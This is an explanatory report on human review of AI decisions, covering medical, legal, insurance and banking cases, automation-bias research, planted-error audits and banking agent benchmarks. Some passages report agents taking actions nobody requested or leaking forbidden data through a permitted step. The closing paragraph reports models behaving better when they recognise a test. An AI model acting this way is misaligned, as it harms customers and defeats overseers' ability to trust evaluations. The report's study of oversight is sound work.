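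A high agreement rate also can't reveal a problem that neither the AI nor the doctor could see. The reviewers judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, whom Bihorac quotes, found nothing in the public documents to show that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. Levothyroxine, a thyroid drug on the list, requires blood tests for safe use. If the last test was abnormal and the patient doesn't mention it, the AI and the reviewer may wrongly agree to renew the prescription. The American College of Physicians likewise objected that agreement rates alone don't establish safety.

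Doctronic notes in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes a similar comparison when considering whether to require access to health records. Ordinary practice is a fair standard, but applying it requires an error rate for ordinary renewals, which the pilot's benchmarks don't include.

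The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. State officials refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That reason applies only to the first phase, but the board was worried about the later phases.

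Liability is less clear than the state's account suggests. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that every prescription is issued under a named doctor's licence, that the company must insure itself, and that patients keep all their legal remedies. It also says the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched". But in the signed agreement, the licensing division promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, as long as the doctor relied on the AI and never dealt with the patient directly.

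According to the JAMA Internal Medicine article, Doctronic's terms of service capped damages and required individual arbitration. The State of Utah says it prohibits companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and its *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists clearer terms among the pilot's improvements. Courts have not yet settled who pays, Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026).

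About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. Utah has expanded the experiment anyway, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported three new pilots in October, including one in which AI issues initial prescriptions for acne. Two doctors must at first approve each of these prescriptions, and a severe adverse event returns every case to full human review.

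### Garfield AI: the client approves each step

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm it had approved to provide legal services through AI. The firm's software, Garfield AI, helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. The winner of a small claim usually can't recover a lawyer's fees from the loser, so it rarely makes sense to pay a solicitor to chase an £800 debt. Garfield offered a first reminder letter for £2.

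The AI deals with the client directly and drafts the letters and court documents. According to the SRA's announcement, it takes a step only after the client has approved it. This is a form of prior approval, but unusually, the client gives it instead of a member of staff. A builder, for example, can confirm that he finished the kitchen in March and that £4,000 is outstanding, but he is less likely to notice that the claim names a company's director instead of the company.

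The SRA dealt with legal errors in other ways. Named solicitors are accountable for the system's output and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance. The AI also may not propose case law, which the SRA considers a high-risk area for language models. A month after the SRA authorised Garfield, the High Court in London considered a claim against Qatar National Bank in which the claimant's side had cited 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research that his client had done with AI. Garfield's clients lose little from the ban on proposing case law, because a claim for an unpaid invoice seldom needs precedents.

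Philip Young, a co-founder and solicitor, said at the launch that he would check all the output at first and move to sampling later. Utah planned the same sequence, but the SRA's announcement doesn't specify how many cases Young must check or what error rate would justify the change.

### California: a clinician must refuse

Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, an AI tool used by a health insurer may not "deny, delay, or modify" care based on medical necessity. A physician or another licensed clinician competent in the issue must decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history.

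An insurer can still use AI to collect the records and compare them with its criteria. Many readers of the law think the AI may also approve a request outright, since an approval doesn't deny, delay or modify anything. This is uncertain because the law reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician. If this reading is right, the law restricts only decisions that go against patients. A bank could copy that design by letting its agent grant small refunds but sending every refusal to a clerk.

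Senate Bill 1120 doesn't stop an insurer's chatbot from talking to patients or telling them about the clinician's refusal. A separate law, Assembly Bill 3030, requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to disclose when generative AI wrote a message to a patient containing clinical information, and to explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed provider has read the message first.

The duty to consider the individual patient addresses a known failure. ProPublica reported in 2023 that, over two months, doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests flagged by software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A rule that required only a doctor's signature would have permitted such reviews. California's wording makes them hard to defend, but the regulator still has to find out how the doctors work.

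### Costs and evidence

| | What the AI may not do | Who bears the main cost | What could change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois therapy law** | Decide on treatment, hold therapeutic conversations, detect emotions or issue unreviewed plans | People who cannot find or afford a therapist; developers who leave the state | A vote of the legislature; the Act sets no test |
| **Utah prescription pilot** | Start or change a drug, renew controlled substances, or act alone before a drug group passes review | Doctronic, which pays the reviewers; patients, if the AI misses a problem | Agreement rates, adverse events and audits; the state can also end the pilot at any time |
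| **Garfield AI** | Take a step without the client's approval or propose case law | The firm's solicitors and insurer; clients, in time spent approving | The SRA's supervision of the firm, with no published threshold |
| **California insurance law** | Deny, delay or modify care as medically unnecessary | Insurers, which pay the clinicians, and probably policyholders | A vote of the legislature, perhaps after audits of insurers' tools |

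Of the four arrangements, only Utah's produces evidence that could be used to revise it. In Illinois, no company can lawfully offer AI therapy, so nobody there can find out whether it has become safe enough to allow. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, possibly Utah, which permits mental health chatbots under a 2025 law that requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits their use of personal information.

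### The case for a ban and the case against

People who seek therapy may be suicidal or may come to depend on whoever answers them, and they often can't judge the answers well. Representative Barbara Hernandez, who championed the Illinois law, said in a statement from the Illinois House Democrats (2025) that unqualified providers and chatbots were "undoubtedly hurting countless people". That is a political claim, but researchers have documented dangerous answers. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore and colleagues (2025) described a user who mentions losing a job and then asks about tall bridges in New York. A commercial therapy chatbot expressed sympathy and gave the height of a bridge. Newer models have since surpassed those in the study, so its results are weak evidence of today's error rate.

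The argument from late harm depends less on the model. In a lawsuit filed in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him over months of conversation. OpenAI denies responsibility. Whatever the court decides, a reviewer who sampled single messages from a long exchange could easily miss where it was heading. Utah's method depends on a doctor being able to judge a renewal from the file, but nobody can tell from one evening's chat whether a lonely user will be more isolated months later.

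A ban, however, does not increase the supply of therapists. Nearly half of American adults with a mental illness receive no treatment in a given year, according to federal surveys. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults to either the chatbot Therabot or a waiting list. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression, a larger improvement than on the waiting list. The trial did not compare Therabot with a human therapist. Because researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, the results support permitting such chatbots under supervision more than permitting them without it.

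People refused a specialised service can also turn to a general chatbot. McBain and colleagues (2025) found in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* that about 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used generative AI for such advice. General chatbots were already a familiar alternative, though this doesn't prove that the Illinois law pushed anyone from Ash to ChatGPT.

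A bank has to consider the same two problems for each task. A wrong refund shows up in its accounts within a day, so the bank can learn from allowing refunds in stages. Bad pension advice may look sensible for ten years, and a review of the first 250 conversations wouldn't reveal the harm. Yet if the bank doesn't let its AI discuss pensions, a customer may ask a general chatbot instead, which isn't required to check whether its advice suits her.

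## Testing whether human review would catch the errors

Prior approval protects customers only if the reviewer can tell a wrong refund from a right one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, breaks this kind of monitoring into parts. Reviewers must have the right information, notice what matters and interpret it correctly. They also need enough time and the power to say no.

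### Why reviewers miss errors

Aviation researchers first described automation bias, and some of the starkest figures now come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

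In the study closest to banking, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a loan or a job and chose one applicant from each pair. One group worked alone, a second had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from an AI that used both. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, but they followed its advice as readily as the second group followed theirs. Prior approval is poorly suited to catching this kind of error because a loan officer who looks at one pair at a time can't easily see a pattern that runs across hundreds of decisions.

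Some people don't defer to automated recommendations, though. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites evidence from Stevenson and Doleac that such recommendations influenced court decisions less over time. The first field trial of such a tool, with 1,891 cases, found no effect. Professionals who learn to ignore the software avoid its mistakes but also miss the benefit of its correct recommendations.

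Boredom is a separate problem. According to human-factors research summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), people watching for a rare signal are less likely to detect it as it becomes rarer and as the watch gets longer. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reported that bank leaders had begun to worry about bored staff missing the mistakes of models that are usually right. If the agent errs in 2% of cases, a clerk sees 49 correct outputs for every wrong one, and a more accurate agent makes the problem worse because its errors are rarer.

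*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They caught 12 of 24 when the defect came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group contained only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but one correct result seems to have been enough to make them less alert.

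Participants also rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect. A bank therefore learns little by asking its reviewers how well they catch errors.

Reviewers under time pressure can miss serious errors even when no AI is involved. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt-collection cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant never replied. Court staff spend an average of four minutes checking more than a dozen legal requirements. The court rejected none of the 92 requests for judgment in a random sample, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, such as an expired time limit.

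Sometimes the approval screen leaves out a fact the reviewer needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The recipient and file name look normal, but several steps earlier the agent filled the file with invoice data that the user had said must not leave the firm. A bank clerk could face the same problem with a routine request to post a replacement card if a thief had changed the customer's address the day before.

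Reviewers may also lack real power to refuse. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of their participants, Gaudeul and colleagues found that people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Dinstein and Kim of Marsh McLennan argue that a firm should first decide what the review is for, then pick a reviewer with the right expertise and the authority to act on it. Even a clerk with formal authority to refuse has a strong reason to approve if only refusals must be explained to a manager.

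### What British firms and supervisors have said

In late 2025, the Bank of England held three roundtables on AI with regulated firms: one for challenger banks and larger UK-focused banks, one for global banks and one for insurers. Its summary records that agentic AI "challenged" the concept of a human in the loop. Several participants suggested that firms put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the outcomes of whole systems.

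These are the firms' views, and the Bank did not endorse them. The headline of a trade press article on the roundtables, *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026), goes further than the Bank's summary. The firms also stand to save money if supervisors accept monitoring in place of a person on every case.

The AI Consortium, a group of firms, technology companies and academics that the Bank of England and the FCA chair together, had a similar debate on 9 February 2026. According to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members noted that keeping a human in the loop may become harder as firms move agents from the back office to market-facing work. One member thought that errors could become so numerous and varied that people would struggle to detect them, and that firms might have to monitor a system's components in real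 time instead of just its outputs. Some members also had doubts about using a kill switch in an emergency, because shutting off one system could block payments elsewhere. The minutes state that members' views are not those of the Bank or the FCA and do not indicate future policy.

Some officials have gone further when speaking for themselves. *Risk.net*'s *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, warned that human oversight of individual outputs does not adequately manage the risks of generative AI. They want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process.

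At the bank's service desk, that would mean a named manager who answers for the data the agent reads, the limits on its refunds, the design of the approval screen and the number of errors that reach customers. Without that manager, the blame for a bad refund falls on the clerk who clicked "approve" but controls none of those things. The officials' warning is not a rule, and it doesn't release a bank from laws that give customers a right to a person. It also isn't an argument for internal assistance in particular, since a bank could follow the advice and still let the agent act alone.

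### The older critique and later results

The academic case against relying on human reviewers predates AI agents. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight such policies require. Green also argued that the promise of oversight helps agencies justify adopting flawed algorithms, and wanted agencies to show evidence that oversight works before relying on it.

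Two years later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. When the AI alone outperformed the person, adding the person tended to make the result worse. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so few involved anything like a current language model.

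Later work is more encouraging about reviewers' decisions, at least when they can check the AI's evidence. Worledge and colleagues gave 66 law students the Los Angeles debt cases, and half the students also saw AI recommendations with quotations from the court files. On average across the requirements, the assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about a quarter faster. They were also more accurate than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, but only by one to three points, which could be chance. They followed some wrong recommendations on questions that unassisted students would have got right, but caught most of the AI's mistakes.

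The students had up to ten minutes per case and a checklist, which the court's own staff don't have. The result shows what review can achieve under good conditions, and a bank has to decide whether to pay for them.

### Errors left at the bank desk

At the hypothetical bank, an agent that handles 10,000 requests a month and errs in 2% of them makes 200 errors. If a clerk spends three minutes reviewing each output and catches 40% of the errors, 120 still reach customers. If the clerk spends eight minutes and catches 80%, 40 reach customers.

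The three-minute review takes 500 hours a month, and the more careful eight-minute review takes 1,333. Staff need 2,000 hours to do all the work themselves, so the eight-minute review uses up two-thirds of the time the agent was supposed to save. The bank must also pay for the software.

Both catch rates are assumptions, but experiments have produced similar rates. The programmers caught 39% of silent defects. In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people refused 45% of unsafe requests when shown a plain prompt and 76% when shown well-organised evidence.

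The link between review time and errors caught is weaker. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy, although slower reviewers did somewhat better once the researchers controlled for other differences. A bank that only tells clerks to take eight minutes may make reviews slower without making them better.

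### Planting known errors

A bank can measure the share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some itself. A small team can take closed cases with known answers, alter the agent's output and add the altered cases to the normal review queue without telling the reviewers. One might refund a fee the customer owed, and another might misstate the deadline for a dispute. The software must stop a planted refund or message from taking effect if the clerk approves it. Airports test their X-ray screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto scans of real bags.

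Reviewers should know that the bank plants errors, but not where. If they catch 40 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 31% and 50%. If they catch eight of 20, the range is 22% to 61%, which is too wide to tell a poor review from a fairly good one.

The bank can also use the result to estimate how many errors reviewers missed. If they caught 80 real errors in the same month and their catch rate is 40%, the agent probably made about 200 errors (80 divided by 0.4), and about 120 got through.

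Planting errors works only if they are as hard to spot as the real ones. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, reviewers corrected 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules to spot. A bank that planted only swapped digits might measure a catch rate of 82%. From 80 caught errors, it would then conclude that the agent had made 98 and that 18 had reached customers, when the true number was 120. The planted errors should therefore copy the mistakes the agent actually makes, with a separate catch rate measured for each type.

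The number of planted errors also matters. Planting a hundred a month would raise the share of wrong outputs in the queue from 2% to about 3%, which would probably change reviewers' behaviour little. The share is usually far higher in experiments. Half of the requests in the approval experiment were unsafe, and four of the seven figures that counted in the experiment on company reports were wrong. Rates measured under those conditions may overstate how many errors a reviewer would catch when only one output in fifty is wrong.

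The bank should also count the correct outputs that reviewers refuse. In the approval experiment, the screen that stopped the most unsafe requests also led people to refuse 14% of the legitimate ones, compared with 8% for a plain prompt. If clerks refused the same share of the bank's 9,800 correct outputs, about 1,370 customers a month would wait longer for something they were owed. The true figure would probably be lower, since clerks who rarely see an error have less reason to be suspicious.

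A high approval rate cannot replace this test. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If a bank's clerks approve 99% of outputs, the approval log cannot show whether the agent is excellent or the clerks are inattentive.

### When staff paste the AI's text

Internal assistance avoids these problems only while clerks write their own replies. A busy clerk can paste the AI tool's answer instead. If clerks paste answers for 3,000 of the 10,000 requests, those replies will contain about 60 errors. If clerks check these replies no better than the three-minute reviewer, 36 errors will reach customers, and the bank's records will list the pasted replies as written by staff.

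This is unrecorded prior approval. The bank can't plant errors in the review queue because the queue doesn't officially exist, and managers may believe they have solved the problem when they have only hidden it.

Evidence from clinics suggests that professionals don't always send AI drafts unchanged. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies. Doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading and took as long as before to reply. They kept the pleasantries but changed the substance.

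Those doctors were answering their own patients under their own licences, and the drafts came from GPT-4, now an old model. Better drafts give staff less reason to edit, and a call-centre clerk has less at stake than a doctor. So the studies show pasting isn't inevitable, but a bank shouldn't assume its staff will behave the same.

A bank can check whether clerks are just pasting the AI's replies. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a customer-support system in which staff record whether they adopted the AI's suggested reply and whether the information behind it was relevant. A bank could also automatically compare each message sent with the AI's draft and record how many seconds passed between them. It should count a nearly identical reply sent ten seconds later as an approval. To make pasting harder, the tool could show clerks the payment record and the policy clause without a draft.

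Staff make mistakes even when they do all the work themselves. The Los Angeles court let through defective claims with no AI to defer to, and the law students without AI were less accurate than those with it. The bank therefore needs to know its clerks' own error rate before it can conclude that internal assistance is safer. If clerks working from the agent's research get 1.5% of requests wrong, customers receive 150 errors a month, more than the 120 that remain after the quick review. If they get 0.3% wrong, customers receive 30, which is fewer than remain after even the careful review.

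### Improving the review

Defenders of prior approval can fairly reply that many of the failures come from badly designed review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 user reports about AI agents partly to failures of user review. In 80 of those 105, users had switched on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. The obvious remedy is to review fewer cases and to review each one properly.

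Checking fewer requests helps only if the bank can pick the ones likely to contain errors. Suppose software flags a quarter of the requests as doubtful and clerks spend eight minutes on each of those. The number of errors they catch depends on how many of the 200 fall in the flagged quarter.

| Review | Hours a month | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three minutes on every request | 500 | 80 | 120 |
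| Eight minutes on every request | 1,333 | 160 | 40 |
| Eight minutes on a flagged quarter with 80% of the errors | 333 | 128 | 72 |
| Eight minutes on a flagged quarter with 50% of the errors | 333 | 80 | 120 |
| Eight minutes on a random quarter | 333 | 40 | 160 |

If the flags find half of the errors, the bank gets the same result as with the quick review of everything, in two-thirds of the time. If they find fewer, more errors reach customers.

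Agents differ in how well they support this kind of sorting. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. That target is far too low for a bank, but the gap suggests that a buyer should ask how well an agent's doubtful cases predict its errors, as well as how many errors it makes.

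Some unflagged cases still need to be checked, because flags miss whole types of error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of US food-benefit payments. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing the flagged cases alone met the study's target in 17 jurisdictions, and adding ordinary review met it in 25. When it flagged all of those errors, the numbers were 21 and 27. The simulation relied on assumed success rates and covered benefit offices, but in a bank too, ordinary review can find errors that the AI isn't able to flag.

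A bank might prefer to replace case-by-case approval with rules written in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that this gave ordinary users less protection. People who approved actions one at a time let through 40.3% of the actions that went beyond what the agent should do. In an initial sample of 94 people, those who first wrote four rules for the agent blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action. A compliance team would probably write better rules than volunteers do, but it should test them on planted cases before it removes the reviewers.

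The evidence for showing reviewers more information is stronger. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, using one of four approval screens. With a short description of the action, volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action cut this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps cut it to 32.5%. A screen that organised the same facts around the action's consequences lowered it to 24.2%, though this last drop could be due to chance. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description, 39 with the full log and 33 with the organised screen. For the late fee, a useful screen would show the payment date, the due date and the policy clause beside the proposed refund, with links to the records.

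The bank should also make it easy for reviewers to reject the AI's output. Beck and colleagues found that people flagged fewer errors when they had to type in the correct figure themselves. They also raised fewer false alarms, so overall accuracy hardly changed. A bank worried about missed errors could still let clerks send doubtful cases to a colleague with one click. A bonus for the most accurate reviewers made no difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts did, so staff who volunteer for an AI project may be poorly suited to checking it.

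Rotating reviewers has the least direct evidence behind it. Research on vigilance supports shorter shifts, since people detect less the longer they monitor, but the nearest workplace study didn't test rotation directly. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 647 customer-service workers at Alibaba in August 2024. Some workers supervised AI chats while handling other customers themselves.

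The supervisors stepped in on their own initiative in 12.3% of the AI's 11,069 chats. An algorithm transferred another 52.7% to them, and the AI finished the rest alone. When the algorithm called them in because a customer was already frustrated, they wrote fewer messages and did less to find a solution, and those customers were more likely to come back with the same problem than customers whose chats were handled by staff throughout. When the same workers served customers without AI, their ratings were slightly higher than before, so the mixed role didn't harm the rest of their work.

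Wang and colleagues suggest that full-time supervisors might spot trouble sooner but could lose their skills and tire of angry customers. They didn't test that arrangement or rotating staff between the two jobs. A bank that already plants errors can run the test itself by comparing a clerk's catch rate in the first hour of reviewing with the rate in the fifth.

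## Testing whether the agent can be trusted to act

The 2% error rate at the hypothetical bank's desk was an assumption. A real bank has to measure the rate separately for each action, because an agent that refunds fees correctly may still handle address changes badly. Cao (2026) argues in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* that an agent's capabilities are only part of the decision, and a bank also has to consider the consequences of errors and who can step in. For each action, the bank can ask how often the agent errs, how much an error costs, whether anyone can reverse it, and how many errors build up before someone notices.

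### Four questions about one action

An agent handling the $30 late fee can err by refunding a fee the customer owed or by refusing to refund one the bank charged wrongly. The bank should count these errors separately because the first costs the bank money and the second costs the customer money. The bank loses at most $30 on a wrong refund, and it can often take the money back because it is still in an account at the bank.

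Reversing an action doesn't always reverse the harm. If an agent wrongly blocks a card, the customer may already have missed a train by the time the bank lifts the block. Staff can restore an old address, but if a thief requested the change, any replacement card sent in the meantime goes to the thief. US rules require card issuers to check that an address change is genuine before sending a replacement card requested within 30 days of the change. An agent that skips this check can let a thief steal money that correcting the address won't recover.

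Whether a mistaken payment can be reversed depends on the payment system. A US bank has five banking days to send a reversal for a mistaken ACH transfer, the kind used for wages and bills, although the recipient may have spent the money by then. A payment through FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment system, is final, so the bank can only ask for the money back.

An agent that acts quickly can turn one fault into many errors. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent's unexpected actions may be hard to spot in real time and that the problems can compound as it keeps acting. The best-known example in finance involved ordinary trading software. In August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital failed to update one of its eight servers, and its system sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, losing the firm more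 than $460 million. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them.

### A simulated bank customer

Developers often test customer-service agents on τ-bench (tau-bench), a benchmark from Sierra, a company that sells such agents. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had a language model play the customer while the agent talked to it, used software tools and followed a written policy.

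*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a banking version with 97 tasks. The agent has to find the bank's rules itself in 698 documents about products and procedures. The average task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. The documents also describe tools that the agent can't use until it finds them there.

In one task, a customer has lost a wallet and asks the agent to freeze a bank card. Given the card's rules and transaction history, the agent has to cancel it instead. In another, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending, so the agent has to resolve the dispute before it submits the second request. Many agents missed this and handled the requests in the order the customer made them.

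At the end of the test, software compares the bank's records with the correct result. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of agents that learn from feedback, all but one of the 97 tasks can be scored without an AI judge. This makes the test hard to pass just by sounding helpful, since an agent that refunds the wrong fee fails even if it apologises warmly.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which adapts the banking test, also requires the agent to tell the customer every necessary fact. It measures whether the agent verified the customer's identity, but doesn't count this in the final score. A bank's own test should fail an agent that changes an address without checking who asked, even if it changes the right one, because it was right only by luck.

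### The latest scores

When Shi and colleagues published the benchmark in March 2026, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of tasks on the first attempt. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* later reported 37.4% for GPT-5.5. By December, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The best score has about doubled in nine months, but the leading model still fails almost half the tasks. The comparison over time is rough because the testers used different setups.

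Shi and colleagues built the tasks to be difficult, and a simple refund needs far fewer than 18 documents, so the result doesn't mean an agent would get half of a bank's fee refunds wrong. Sierra reports that leading models routinely score above 80% on the older airline, retail and telecom versions.

Knowing how agents fail is more useful to a bank than knowing their overall score. In March, the best result was only 39.7% even when the agent received exactly the documents it needed, so much of the difficulty was in applying the rules. Shi and colleagues used language models to sort the failures by cause. About 23% came from poor searches and unwarranted assumptions, 14.5% from products whose terms affected each other, and 5% from doing things in the wrong order.

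Another 4% came from agents believing the customer. In one task, the system shows that a dispute is still under review, but the customer claims that the bank has approved it and asks for the money. Many agents paid without checking. This was the smallest of the four groups, but at a real bank it could be the most expensive, since a customer who lies and gets paid will probably try again.

Sierra describes another problem, in which an agent does everything the customer asked and then takes an action nobody requested. It might order a replacement card and also file a fraud dispute. A bank that checks only whether the card arrived would miss the dispute.

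In September, Artificial Analysis replaced the banking test in its main index with AutomationBench-AA, which has 657 office workflows in areas such as finance and customer support. Breaking any guardrail reduces the score for that task to zero. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% with credit for partly finished work, but fully completed 41.6% of workflows without a violation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did so for 32.1%. Full completion is the relevant measure for a bank, because an agent that cancels a lost card but doesn't order a new one leaves the customer without a card.

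### Succeeding every time

An agent that succeeds on its first attempt at a task may fail on later ones, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its failures are independent, its chance of succeeding in all eight of eight attempts is 0.9^8, or about 43%.

Failures are rarely independent, though. GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of the banking tasks on the first attempt. If every task were equally hard and every failure independent, it would succeed four times in a row about 2% of the time (0.374 to the fourth power). Sierra reports that it did so 20.6% of the time. The agent evidently gets some tasks right nearly every time and others almost never.

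Suppose a bank compares two agents that both succeed 90% of the time. The first fails at random on any type of request. The second handles nine out of ten types perfectly and always fails on the tenth. If the bank picks a type at random and tests it eight times, the first agent has a 43% chance of succeeding every time and the second has a 90% chance.

The second agent is better for a bank that tests it properly, because the bank can find the type of request that fails and send those requests to staff. If the bank doesn't find it, every customer who makes such a request gets the wrong answer, and trying again won't help. A customer of the first agent would probably succeed on a second attempt.

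An agent can also repeat an error across many customers, even when the task is easy. An outdated fee table causes errors in every conversation that relies on it, and a supplier's update to the model can change thousands of decisions overnight. Clerks who share a bad manual are less likely to all make the same error, because some will remember the old rule or ask a colleague.

Princeton's *Benchmark*, a leaderboard based on a cleaned-up set of the airline tasks, rates agents on consistency, predictability, robustness and safety as well as accuracy. Predictability may matter as much to a bank as a few points of accuracy, because the bank can send doubtful cases to staff only if it can tell which ones they are.

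### What simulated customers leave out

The simulated customers follow a script. Some make false claims, but unlike fraudsters, they don't study the agent, change their approach after a refusal or tell others what worked. Fraudsters may also try to influence the agent through a document it reads as well as through the conversation, and they need to succeed only once. If an approach works 1% of the time, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. An agent with an excellent average score can therefore still protect a payment system poorly, so a bank needs separate tests by people who are trying to deceive the agent.

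Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated customers are simplified and don't reflect the range of expertise, local expressions, bad grammar and ambiguity among real customers. The simulation works fairly well, since the annotators found errors serious enough to spoil the task in only four of 194 conversations. But a widow closing her husband's account may not know which of his accounts are joint, and she may answer a question the agent didn't ask.

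The bank's rules also don't change during the test. Real banks change fees and leave old instructions on their internal websites, so a score from March may be based on rules that no longer apply. A bank should repeat its tests whenever it changes a relevant policy or its supplier changes the model.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test and telling it an incorrect one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions. A bank can't assume that an agent will always behave better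 in use than in tests, because the next model may guess the purpose correctly and look better in testing than it is.

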